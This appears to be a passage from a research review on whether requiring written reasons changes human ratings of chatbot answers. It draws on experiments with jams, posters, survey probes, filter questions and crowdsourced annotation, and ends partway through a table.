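Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) found more support for the course experiment when they repeated it with some changes in *Thinking too much or too little?*. Students who reflected on their decision processes distinguished less between important and unimportant information about the courses, and they processed less information overall. They also said they had not weighted the information as they should have. This suggests that reflecting on one's reasons can replace thinking about the thing itself. An evaluator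 who is busy writing an explanation might likewise read the chatbot's answer less thoroughly.

### What the critics dispute

Newell and Shanks object to the popular lesson that too much thinking is bad. They point out that the students' ratings of the jams closely matched the reasons they had written, so the students evidently knew what their ratings were based on, even if the experts based theirs on other things. Students may also have felt pressure to be consistent, because they thought someone might compare their reasons with their ratings.

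The delay between tasting and writing is another possible cause. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have relied on whatever they could still remember and name. In an early version of the study, five students wrote about each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings matched the experts' more closely. With so few students, this is only a hint, but an evaluator using the invented form would also write about each answer before reading the next.

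The poster study weakens both of these explanations. The students could see the posters while they wrote, so they didn't have to rely on memory. They knew they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter threw the sheets away before the ratings. Some people may want to be consistent even when nobody is checking, but the students were under little outside pressure. Evaluators filling in a real form would be under much more, because their reasons stay on the screen and the team receives them with the rating. Their ratings could therefore shift further towards their written reasons than the students' ratings did.

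Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". Some researchers went further and argued that people make better complex decisions if something distracts them from thinking. The critics have a stronger case against this broader claim. In one early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after deliberation. Newell and Shanks describe a later experiment with almost 400 participants in which distraction had no advantage.

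Wilson and Schooler do not seem to have published a reply to this critique. In a broader debate, Newell and Shanks had already doubted that unconscious processes affect decisions at all, in their review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that the review understates the evidence for such processes. In support of Newell and Shanks, *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* found across five studies that people often report accurately how they made a choice.

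Both sides of this exchange accept that the ratings agreed closely with the reasons. They disagree about why the students' first reactions matched the experts' and whether those reactions were better. A team can design a form without resolving this disagreement, because the design depends on whether the things people find easy to write are also the things the score is supposed to measure.

### When explaining helps

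Having to explain a judgment can also improve it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to someone else. They concluded that this leads to careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience also needs to care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a judgment than in the outcome, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation.

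Without these conditions, people tend to take an easier option. They can move towards the audience's opinion if they know it, and they tend to defend what they said if they have already committed themselves. Extra effort can also make judgments worse. In some of the experiments, people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use everything they knew.

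Putting the text box first meets one of these conditions, because evaluators must explain themselves before they commit to a number. Whether the other conditions are met depends on how the team treats evaluators. If they know that the team wants the new chatbot to win, they may write reasons in its favour and then score accordingly. If the team rejects work that differs from the majority, evaluators have a motive to guess what others will say. Accountability is more likely to help when evaluators don't know which chatbot wrote an answer and their supervisors discuss the quality of their reasoning with them.

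*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. A procedure is reactive if measuring or asking about a judgment changes it. Thinking aloud, which means saying whatever is already going through one's mind, made practically no difference to performance (the average correlation was −0.03). But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better than the silent group. Both kinds of speaking tended to make people slower.

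The difference makes sense because people who think aloud only voice thoughts they already have, while people who explain must come up with new ones. When a task has a correct answer, these new thoughts can expose a mistake, as when someone explaining a move in a logic puzzle realises that it breaks a rule. Someone explaining why they like a jam also comes up with new thoughts, but nothing in the task corrects them if those thoughts are irrelevant.

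Asking people about their reasons doesn't always change their judgment. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues in which people learned to make predictions from several cues. On every trial, they rated how much they had relied on each cue, and their overall accuracy was no different from that of people who gave no such ratings. They had a fixed list of cues to rate, so they didn't have to look for new reasons, as people do when they are given a blank text box.

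### An evaluator who writes before scoring

Applied to AI outputs, these experiments suggest that writing first will give more weight to whatever is easy to name and less to the overall impression. Suppose the right score for an answer depends on two kinds of quality that vary equally and independently, one easy to name and the other hard. If the right score gives them weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the evaluator gives them $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the right ones is

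$$\frac{a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}\,\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

In the next table, the evaluator weights the two kinds equally when giving only a score, but weights them 0.7 and 0.3 after writing reasons. All the weights are invented.

| Request to the chatbot | Right weights: easy to name, hard to name | Score only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose of a medicine | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
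| Message to a grieving friend | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The same shift in weights improves the scores for one request and worsens them for the other. If an evaluator had already used the right weights for the medicine question, a further shift of 0.2 would lower the correlation only from 1 to 0.97. So requiring an explanation is fairly safe when most of what matters is easy to name.

Giving reasons first helps most with checkable errors, because an evaluator who rereads the answer for something to write about may find more of them. This works only if the evaluator checks the facts. Someone who writes "accurate and well explained" without looking up a false but plausible date will still miss the error.

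When explanations of tone fail, it is probably because they are true but incomplete. An evaluator may find a reply to the grieving friend cold without being able to say which sentence makes it so. They write that it is clear, polite and free of mistakes, then give it a 5 because everything they have written is positive. An experienced editor might be able to name the problem, and Wilson and colleagues found that giving reasons affected ratings mainly among students who had taken fewer art courses.

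Merits, like faults, can be easy to name. In the poster study, the humorous posters gained because people could easily say what was good about them. The counterpart in a chatbot's answer might be headings, numbered steps or many examples, which an evaluator can list without deciding whether they helped. Writing reasons first might therefore raise the scores of long, tidy answers and lower those of short answers whose main merit is that they leave out what isn't needed.

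The effect should be small when there are few plausible reasons to choose from. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, where the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. A chatbot's conversion of miles to kilometres is similar, since there is little to say beyond whether it is right. It also seems to matter whether people are asked to explain their feelings. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which people who concentrated on their feelings without trying to explain them did not have their attitudes disrupted in the same way. For a question about tone, asking raters what it felt like to receive the reply may do less harm than asking for the reasons behind their score.

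Practice might not remove the effect. In another experiment that Wilson and colleagues mention, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. But they thought about the same subject each time, while an evaluator explains a rating for a new answer each time and may develop standard phrases.

Wilson's earlier work also found that attitudes people express after analysing their reasons are poor predictors of what they do later. If this holds for chatbots, asking for reasons first would make scores worse at predicting which chatbot people keep using, at least for conversation and creative writing. A team with usage records could compare scores from forms that do and don't ask for reasons first with what users later did, as Garg and Johari compared freelancers' ratings with whether clients rehired them.

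## Can a reason asked for afterwards change the ratings?

On the invented form, the text box comes after the 1 to 5 scale, so the evaluator picks a number before writing anything. For a single answer, this order may well prevent what happened with the jams and posters, where people wrote their reasons first and then gave ratings to match. But in a session of 40 answers, evaluators have seen the box before they give the last 39 ratings, so they know they will have to justify them. If the box is on the same screen as the scale, or the instructions mention it, they know this before the first rating too.

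A request for reasons can affect a rating that comes before it in four ways: anticipation, going back, carry-over and avoidance of work.

An evaluator who expects to write a justification may start collecting reasons while still reading the output. The form then works much like one that asks for the explanation before the score. Being accountable for the score may make evaluators more careful, or it may make them choose a number that is easy to defend.

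Evaluators change their ratings while they write their explanations. An evaluator who is explaining a 4 may notice that the chatbot got the date of a treaty wrong and lower the rating to 2, which is an improvement. Another may give a 2 to a reply that feels cold and then raise it to 3 because they can't say what is wrong with the reply, which probably doesn't improve the rating.

Explaining one rating can affect how an evaluator rates the next item. An evaluator who has just written two sentences about missing sources will probably look for sources in the next answer, even if they had ignored them until then.

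Raters may avoid scores that take more effort to explain. They can justify a 4 with just "clear and helpful", but for a 2 they have to describe what went wrong. This can affect ratings only if raters expect to have to explain their scores, but it should then push them towards the scores that are quickest to explain.

### Surveys with and without probes

The closest equivalent in survey research is the web probe, an open question in an online survey that asks how or why the respondent answered a closed question. Researchers mostly use probes to find out whether people understand a questionnaire. *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys* (Hadler, 2025) tested whether probes also affect the answers, in a randomised experiment where respondents got identical survey questions with or without probes.

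Respondents who got probes abandoned the survey more often, went back to earlier questions more often and changed more of their answers. In most cases, though, the probes did not affect how people processed the closed questions or what they answered.

People could change more ratings while the ratings stayed the same overall because a few small changes barely affect an average. If 4% of evaluators change a rating by one point, the average moves by at most 0.04, and it doesn't move at all if half of them go up and half go down. Going back can therefore affect the score of a particular chatbot answer, especially if only one or two people rated it, without noticeably changing the average of hundreds of ratings.

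Hadler's result is the best evidence that asking for reasons afterwards does little harm, but it comes from surveys, where each question differs from the last and people often already have an opinion. Evaluators answer the same question about one text after another and form each opinion on the spot, which leaves more room for carry-over between ratings and for reasons to shape the opinion. Unlike most survey respondents, evaluators may also have a supervisor who reads what they write.

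An effect too small to show up in a survey could still matter to a team comparing two similar chatbots. With 500 people in each of two groups, for example, the margin of error for the difference between their average answers is about 0.12 standard deviations, which is enough to hide a shift of 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

### The cost of one text box

Malte Luebker measured the effect of a single optional text box in an experiment on 22,306 visitors to a German salary comparison website. The study appeared in a special issue, *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys* (Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues, 2021). After visitors entered details of their job, the website asked whether they would recommend their occupation to a young person. They could choose from four answers, ranging from "Yes, definitely" to "No, definitely not", or skip the question and go to their results.

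Luebker randomly assigned visitors to one of three versions. One had no text box, one had a small box on the same page as the question, and one had the box on the next page. The text above the box said that visitors could give reasons in a few keywords if they liked.

| | No box | Box on same page | Box on next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to skip the question | 16.6% | 42.0% | 17.5% |
| Left the survey | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
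| Wrote a meaningful comment | n/a | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Said "yes", of those who answered | 76% | 75% | 75% |

Many fewer people answered the closed question when the optional comment box was on the same page. The survey lost about 3.7 answers to the closed question for each meaningful comment it gained. When the box was on the next page, people answered the closed question as usual because they hadn't seen the box yet, but a few more left the survey when it appeared. Luebker therefore recommends putting the box on a separate page.

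The layout may have caused some of the damage. The box was between the four answers and the option to skip, which could have made skipping stand out more, and Luebker did not test other positions. Some visitors may also have thought that choosing an answer committed them to explaining it.

The last row of the table, calculated from Luebker's counts, is the most relevant to ratings. Putting the box on the same page reduced the number of answers by about a third, but the remaining answers split between "yes" and "no" almost exactly as before. The simplest explanation is that the box changed whether people answered but not what they thought. The box could also have changed some opinions while the loss of certain respondents cancelled out the effect, but that would be quite a coincidence.

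Visitors had come for salary figures and could freely skip the question, but a paid evaluator usually has to answer. For evaluators who would rather skip it, the easiest answer is a middling or fairly good score with a few stock words. So the unwillingness that Luebker measured as missing answers might show up on a compulsory form as careless ratings, which are harder to spot.

Putting the text box on the same page as the closed question reduced the odds that people answered the closed question by about 65% on computers and 77% on smartphones. Yet smartphone users were more likely to write a meaningful comment (9.0%, compared with 5.3% on computers). Their comments were about a third shorter but covered as many themes. Luebker suggests that a text box is more prominent on a small screen and splits people more sharply into those who do everything and those who do as little as possible. If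 evaluators split in the same way, adding a text box would increase the differences between them even if it didn't change the average rating.

If strict evaluators are more likely to quit than lenient ones, the average rating can also rise without anyone changing their mind. In this experiment, the box on the next page made an extra 1.4% of people leave. Even if all of them would have rated one point lower than everyone else, the average would rise by only about 0.014. A long session with compulsory justifications could lose far more people.

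### Where to put the box and how often

Researchers who use web probes usually put them on a separate page. Behr and Neuert (2023) advise this because it keeps answering the closed question distinct from explaining the answer. On a rating form, a separate page hides the explanation box while the evaluator chooses a number, but after the first item the evaluator knows the box is coming. The separate page can still prevent evaluators from changing a rating once they reach the box, if the software doesn't let them go back.

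The team could also ask for all the reasons at the end. This removes anticipation and carry-over, at least in an evaluator's first session, but the reasons may be worse. *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* (Hadler, 2025) describes another experiment, in which probes about three quality-of-life questions came either directly after each question or later in the survey. When the probes came later, people took longer to recall the question and were less likely to give an interpretable answer to one of the three probes.

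They also drew more on the questions they had answered in between. Someone who rates their life as a whole, and then their relationship and their health, may later report having thought about their relationship when rating their life, even though they hadn't. This happened only when people answered in their own words, not when they ticked reasons on a list. An evaluator who explains their rating of the third answer after reading the fortieth can at least reread the third answer, but they may explain the old score by a standard they adopted later.

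It is less clear how many justifications people will put up with. *Asking probing questions in web surveys* (Behr et al., 2012) found that each additional probe lowered the odds of a meaningful answer, even though the survey had only three. The people who kept answering wrote slightly more as the number of probes increased. Luebker's review of earlier work describes a later study by Neuert and Lenzner, who gave people either 13 or 21 probes and found no loss of quality with 21. Scanlon compared two survey rounds that were identical apart from the probes and concluded that probes did not make people less likely to finish.

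These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The people who answered 21 probes were helping to test a questionnaire, so explaining their answers was the purpose of the task, and 13 probes are already a lot. Evaluators also write as part of their job. However, none of these comparisons shows whether writing nineteen justifications changes the twentieth rating.

Repetition changes what people write. Behr and Neuert warn that people who repeatedly see the same kind of probe get used to it, and may not read a different probe if it looks the same. Meitinger, Braun and Behr (2018), in *Sequence matters in web probing*, saw a related problem. They asked 1,354 people in five countries to rate on a seven-point scale how important it is that people convicted of serious crimes lose their citizen rights. Everyone then got three probes, each on its own screen. Half were asked to explain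 their rating, then say which rights they had in mind, then define "serious crime". The other half got the probes in reverse order.

The order of the three probes affected the quality and content of what people wrote and how motivated they were, though not in the same way in every country. When asked for a definition, people sometimes give their reasons, and are then asked for those reasons in a later probe. One British respondent complained in capital letters of having already answered. A form that asks for an explanation of the rating, then the answer's main fault, and then a suggested improvement could easily provoke the same reaction. The experiment can't show whether that irritation affects scores, because the probes came after the only rating in the comparison, whereas raters using a form would go straight on to the next item.

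### Answers that lead to more questions

Survey researchers have studied work avoidance most closely with filter questions, which determine whether a person gets follow-up questions. A survey about spending might ask whether someone has bought a coat this month and, if so, what it cost and where they bought it, then do the same for shoes and other items. In this "interleafed" format, people soon notice that answering "no" lets them skip the follow-ups. In the "grouped" format, they answer all the filters before they see any follow-ups.

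In earlier experiments with questions about mental health, people said "yes" to later filters less often in the interleafed format. They might have wanted to shorten the interview or to avoid talking about their mental health. *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) therefore used mostly harmless topics, and the format still generally made a difference. The effect grew as people went through more filters, as expected if they were learning the pattern, and it was larger when the follow-up questions were harder.

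People might say "yes" to everything in the grouped format (acquiescence), so more "yes" answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Kreuter and colleagues could check some of the answers, and were surprised to find that the grouped format was no more accurate. People also left more of the follow-up questions unanswered in that format.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) investigated this in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, using a telephone survey whose answers they could compare with high-quality administrative records. This time the grouped answers were more accurate. The records strongly supported the idea that people in the interleafed format gave false "no" answers to avoid follow-ups (called motivated misreporting or underreporting), and gave less support to acquiescence as an explanation. However, people didn't always underreport. Together,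 the two studies make a good case that some people adjust their answers to save effort, though a team can't assume its own evaluators will.

Grouping also has drawbacks. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2018) examined both formats using parts of an American survey of household spending, and its interviews suggest that the grouped format may be more mentally demanding. For evaluators, grouping would mean rating all the answers first and justifying the ratings afterwards, with the same memory problems as in Hadler's experiment on late probes.

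### A reason only for a 1 or a 2

A team might want reasons only for low ratings, because those answers need fixing. Suppose the invented form opened the text box only after a rating of 1 or 2. Evaluators would soon learn that they can skip the explanation by giving a 3. If they behave like people who answer filter questions, they will give fewer 1s and 2s and more 3s, especially later in the session and when the form requires a long explanation. No experiment with numerical ratings of AI outputs seems to have tested this prediction.

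The consequences could be worse than a slightly inflated average. In this made-up example, a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 get a 3 instead:

| | Deserve a 2 | Deserve a 3 | Deserve a 4 | True mean | Mean on this form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot P | 40% | 0% | 60% | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| Chatbot Q | 10% | 55% | 35% | 3.25 | 3.28 |

Chatbot P's score rises more than Q's because P has more bad answers that can be overrated, and P overtakes Q. The team would also receive written reasons for only 30% of P's answers, although 40% deserved a 2. The missing reasons would mostly be for answers whose faults the evaluator found hard to explain.

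The experiments with numerals showed that people take hints from the design of a scale. Evaluators may infer from a box that opens only for low scores that such scores are unusual and need special justification, so even those who aren't lazy could avoid them. But an evaluator who is annoyed by a bad answer may welcome the chance to complain.

Beck and colleagues came closest to testing the prediction, in their experiment on checking carbon emission figures. A randomly chosen half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others could move on. Participants judged each figure "correct" or "incorrect" instead of rating it, and the extra work was finding a number in a table instead of writing a reason.

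People who had to supply the correct value marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more real errors through, as the prediction implies, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. The researchers describe the tendency to save work as weak.

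The drop in false alarms makes sense because someone who suspects an error has to search the table for the right value, and will realise the figure was correct if they find it again. A justification can provide a similar check if the evaluator has to point to something specific, such as the false sentence in a chatbot's answer. If "not very helpful" is enough, the extra work discourages low scores without making the remaining low scores more accurate.

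Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the emission figures and another group correct the ones marked as wrong, so that nobody gains by overlooking an error. This suits emission figures because anyone can look them up. A second rater can look for faults in an answer that got a 2, but can't say why the first rater gave it that score.

A simpler precaution is to require the same explanation for every score. This removes the most obvious incentive to favor certain scores, but evaluators may still find some scores easier to explain than others.

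### Asking at random

In 1966, the American sociologist Howard Schuman suggested another way to limit the burden, the "random probe", in which interviewers ask people to explain only a few of their answers, chosen at random. Smith (1988) describes the method in *Random Probes of GSS Questions*. In Schuman's original study, each respondent had to explain 10 of 200 answers. In 1984, the General Social Survey (GSS), a large survey of American adults, asked each person to explain just one. The probes covered 25 questions, and 55 to 65 people explained their answer to each.

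On a rating form, the evaluator would submit a score before the software decided at random whether to ask for a reason. The score doesn't affect the chance of being asked, so giving a 3 instead of a 2 no longer avoids the text box. Evaluators also write much less. If the software asks about one rating in ten, a session of 40 answers requires about four justifications, and writing each one can directly affect only the ratings of the next few answers.

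If evaluators don't know about the explanation box, showing it at random also delays when they start to expect it. If the box has a one in ten chance of appearing after each rating, they give about ten ratings on average before first seeing it, compared with one on the usual form. This works only in an evaluator's first session, because those who return will know about the box.

Once evaluators know that any score might be questioned, they may prepare to defend every score, so asking for reasons only occasionally may affect their ratings nearly as much as always asking. Hess and Singer raise a similar concern about surveys in *The Role of Respondent Debriefing Questions in Questionnaire Development*, where they suggest that respondents might see follow-up questions as a way of checking up on them. They also note that the effect of such questions on later answers needs more study.

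Random probes don't stop people from changing their answers, either. One category in Schuman's coding scheme includes respondents who abandon their original answer while explaining it. In the 1984 survey, at most about 7% of the explanations fell into this category, and in most or all of those cases the respondent gave a misleading explanation or couldn't give one. So people rarely changed their minds, at least when they explained a single answer to an interviewer.

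That survey also had no probes in the middle of a set of questions with a shared introduction, to avoid interrupting the flow. An evaluation session is one long set of this kind, so every probe interrupts it. But because the probes are placed at random, a team can measure their effect by comparing the ratings that come just after a probe with the rest. If writing a justification makes evaluators stricter with the next answer, those ratings will be lower on average.

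The main drawback is that most ratings have no explanation. Smith points out that even 50 or so explanations per question can exaggerate or miss a theme, and AI evaluations often have only a few evaluators per answer. If three evaluators rate each answer and each rating has a one-in-ten chance of a probe, only 27% of the chatbot's answers would get any written reason. That is enough to learn how evaluators understand "helpfulness" and what they generally complain about, but not to tell developers what was wrong with each answer.

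## What happens when annotators must give reasons?

Survey respondents usually explain only a few answers, but annotators, like evaluators, may have to explain dozens of judgments in a row. Experiments with annotators are therefore closer to the invented form than surveys are, although in some of them annotators gave an excerpt rationale (a passage copied or highlighted from the judged item) instead of a free-text justification.

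### Twice the time, similar labels

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested whether small changes to instructions affect people as much as they affect language models. They hired American annotators online for two tasks. In one, annotators read short descriptions of events and picked the emotion from 13 labels, such as "pride", "boredom" and "no-emotion". In the other, they rated how offensive social media comments were on a five-point verbal scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Each task had ten versions of the instructions, and ten annotators judged each text under each version. Each annotator saw only one version, with 20 texts and two attention checks.

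In one version of the emotion task, annotators also had to justify their labels. This request appeared above every text, so they knew before choosing a label that they would have to explain it. Their median time was about 16 minutes, compared with 7 or 8 minutes for the other versions. They spent roughly 44 seconds per text instead of 20, so they evidently did the extra work. Yet their labels did not differ significantly from those of annotators who got the basic instructions.

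Li, Papay and Klinger used a chi-square statistic (χ²) to measure how much the labels differed from those in the basic version. This statistic adds up the differences between two groups' labels over all the texts.

| Change to the emotion instructions | χ² | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in a different order | 361 | No |
| Confidence score requested | 390 | No |
| "Or" changed to "and" in the list of labels | 425 | No |
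| Justification requested | 427 | No |
| "Please be careful" added | 465 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Labels misspelled, such as "bordom" | 470 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Labels replaced by near-synonyms | 767 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Asking for a justification made about as much difference as changing "or" to "and". That word change is unlikely to affect how people read emotions, so both differences are probably close to what would appear by chance between any two groups of ten annotators.

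Changing the label "fear" to "terror" and "sadness" to "grief" caused the largest shift. This is unsurprising, since a person can be afraid without being terrified. New labels also changed the offensiveness ratings, as did replacing the five verbal points with a numbered scale from 1 to 7. Some of the numbered scale's effect is automatic, because people had two more points to spread their answers over.

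When Li, Papay and Klinger asked annotators how confident they were, from 1 to 5, the offensiveness ratings changed significantly but the emotion labels did not. Unsure annotators may have relied less on middling ratings to express doubt because the form gave them a separate place for it. If so, asking for a justification might also affect ratings more than labels. But the researchers ran 18 such tests, so they could expect about one significant result by chance alone, and this one reached only the weakest of their three significance levels.

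The study asked five language models, but no people, to justify their offensiveness ratings. All five models changed their ratings more in response to this instruction than they did, on average, in response to trivial rewordings, but that is little help in predicting what people would do.

### Why a non-significant result does not show that nothing changed

A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if the form had no effect. An unsurprising result can mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. To show that two forms are equivalent, researchers have to decide how large a difference they could ignore and then show that the true difference is probably smaller than that.

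Suppose a team compares ratings with and without a text box, and decides beforehand that a change of up to 0.1 points doesn't matter. These are three results it might get:

| Estimated effect of the text box | 95% interval | Significant? | Small enough to ignore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.25 to 0.15 | No | Can't tell |
| −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 | No | Yes |
| −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |

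The first two results are non-significant, but only the second shows that the forms are equivalent for the team's purposes. In the first, the text box might have lowered ratings by a quarter of a point. The third shows a real effect that is too small to matter. The team has to choose its limit before it sees the data, because otherwise it could pick one wide enough to fit the results.

Li, Papay and Klinger's result is most like the first row, except that a chi-square statistic doesn't provide an interval. The statistic responds to any kind of difference on any text, which makes it poor at detecting a small shift in the same direction on every text. For example, annotators might pick "no-emotion" slightly less often when they have to explain their choice, because it is hard to say why a text contains no emotion. A better test for that shift would compare how often the two groups used the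 label overall.

The statistic also treats all the answers as independent, although each annotator gave 20. Some annotators may habitually favour certain labels, which can make chance differences look significant. So the contrast between "Please be careful" (465, significant) and the justification (427, not significant) is poor evidence that one request matters and the other doesn't.

In the experiment, requiring a justification changed annotators' choice of emotion labels much less than changing the available labels did. This is consistent with Hadler's finding that web probes mostly leave survey answers unchanged.

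### Copying out the evidence

Requiring annotators to support their ratings with excerpts has produced much larger effects. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate how relevant web pages were to a search, using a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In one version, workers gave only this rating. In another, they also had to copy and paste two or three sentences from the page that supported it. If the page had no suitable text, they typed a fixed phrase instead, which happened about 10% of the time.

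In each version, five workers judged each of 700 pages. McDonnell and colleagues compared the workers' ratings with expert judgments from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. They measured agreement between workers with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, as with Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
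| Accuracy of one worker (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one worker (three levels of relevance) | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined (relevant or not) | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined (three levels) | 75% | 84% |
| Agreement between workers (relevant or not) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between workers (three levels) | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

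McDonnell and colleagues ignored the content of the annotators' excerpts in this comparison, so any gain comes from requiring annotators to provide them. An earlier trial with 70 pages showed much the same pattern.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. With only two possible verdicts, a kappa of 0.61 means that two workers gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. If they agreed that often but were right only 65% of the time, they must have shared many mistakes. A majority vote of five workers could then have been right on at most about 78% of the pages, but McDonnell and colleagues report 86%. The results for the version with excerpts have the same problem. Every measure favours the excerpts, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

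The cause of the effect is also unclear. The paper doesn't say whether the software assigned workers to the two versions at random. Both versions paid five cents a page, so workers who wanted easy money might have preferred the one without excerpts.

It also doesn't say whether workers pasted the excerpt before or after choosing the rating. In a later stage of the study, other workers read that "Tom" had judged a page and had also provided a quotation to support his decision. This wording suggests that the rating came first, but doesn't confirm the form's layout. The order may not have mattered much for experienced workers, who knew from previous pages that they would need an excerpt. The 8% of workers who judged 20 or more pages made about half of all the judgments.

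Requiring excerpts probably helped mainly by making careless work less attractive. McDonnell and colleagues let anyone take part and didn't screen workers with test questions. About 54% of the pages were relevant, so a worker who called every page relevant would have had an accuracy not far below the 65% that workers achieved without excerpts. Finding a believable excerpt for a random rating takes about as much effort as judging the page properly. A team with trained, motivated evaluators has less carelessness to remove, so it should expect a smaller gain.

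Excerpts also suit judgments of relevance. A sentence about adopting dogs is a good reason to call a page relevant to someone who wants to adopt a dog. On the invented form, an evaluator could paste a false claim from a chatbot's answer to support a 2 for helpfulness, but couldn't paste a warning that the answer should have included. Requiring an excerpt might therefore make evaluators pay more attention to what an answer says than to what it leaves out.

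*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) again drew on more than 10,000 relevance judgments from Mechanical Turk and reported that ratings were more reliable when workers gave reasons, with almost no extra time needed by experienced workers. It appears to be a longer account of the same research, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

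### Better ratings, or better use of the reasons?

McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to filter the ratings after workers had submitted them. When several people pick similar passages from a page, they are more likely to have judged it correctly. Dropping the ratings whose excerpts had little in common with anyone else's raised the accuracy of five workers' combined ratings from 92% to 96%, by removing some of the worse judgments rather than changing any.

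The same filter could do harm on a form for chatbot answers. If four evaluators quote the friendly opening of an answer and the fifth quotes a dangerous dose of medicine near the end, the filter would discard the most useful rating.

In another version of the task, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt, and other workers then reviewed both and could confirm or change the rating. One worker and one reviewer reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 80% for two workers who each gave a rating and an excerpt independently. One worker and four reviewers reached 96%.

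In one example, a worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but the excerpt described dogs that needed a new home and mentioned adoption fees. A reviewer noticed the contradiction and changed the rating to "Definitely Relevant". The first worker had probably clicked the wrong option. A written reason on the invented form could likewise reveal that an evaluator had read the scale backwards, even if writing it did not affect the score.

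Reviewers agreed with each other more than workers in any other version did (0.85 for relevant or not), partly because they had all seen the same first rating and the same excerpt. A team that shows one evaluator's reasons to the next may get more agreement even when the first evaluator is wrong.

### Highlighting words in film reviews

An experiment in *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) provides some incidental evidence about agreement. It was designed to test whether developers should spend a limited budget on more labels or on explanations of existing ones. Mechanical Turk workers classified 200 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with three workers per sentence. Some gave only the label, and others also highlighted the words that supported it.

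Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.74 for labels alone and 0.70 for labels with highlights. If the sentences were about evenly split between positive and negative, the three workers were not unanimous on about 39 sentences when they only labeled and about 45 when they also highlighted. By a rough calculation, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. These results give no sign that highlighting made the labels more consistent.

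This result may differ from McDonnell and colleagues' because Joshi and colleagues removed workers who submitted low-effort responses, such as empty ones. If compulsory excerpts mainly deter careless work, they can't do much once the careless workers are gone. The tasks also differed. A single sentence is easy to read in full, while someone judging a web page may stop early unless they have to find a quotation.

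The two studies also differ on how much time explanations add. Joshi and colleagues estimated 141 seconds for a label alone, 110 for highlighting words when the label was already given, and 263 for both, slightly more than the two separate tasks combined. Their workers seem to have treated the explanation as a second task, whereas McDonnell and colleagues think that people form a reason anyway when they judge something, so recording it takes almost no extra time. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the extra time in the web-page study disappeared only among workers who had judged many pages.

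Annotators probably take longer to compose a free-text justification than to paste a sentence. In the emotion experiment, writing a justification added more than 20 seconds per text. At that rate, a session of 40 chatbot answers would take about a quarter of an hour longer, and fatigue could affect the later ratings more.

### Reading reasons instead of writing them

People who read a justification instead of writing their own see considerations that someone else chose, and these can change ratings a lot. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to everyday questions from 1 ("Impossible") to 5 ("Very likely"). With each answer, people read an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o.

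One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer to rate was "bedroom". The argument against it was that people in many households share a bedroom and may not have much privacy there. This drew readers' attention to a circumstance they might not have considered, but gave them no new facts about the person in the question.

Half of the 200 answers were correct and half were wrong. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for 3,000 ratings in total. The table shows how the average rating differed from the average without any argument, first for questions about social situations and then for questions about general knowledge.

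| | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | −0.26, −0.44 | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.75, −0.65 |
| Wrong answers | +0.47, +0.45 | −0.49, −0.45 | +0.05, −0.17 |

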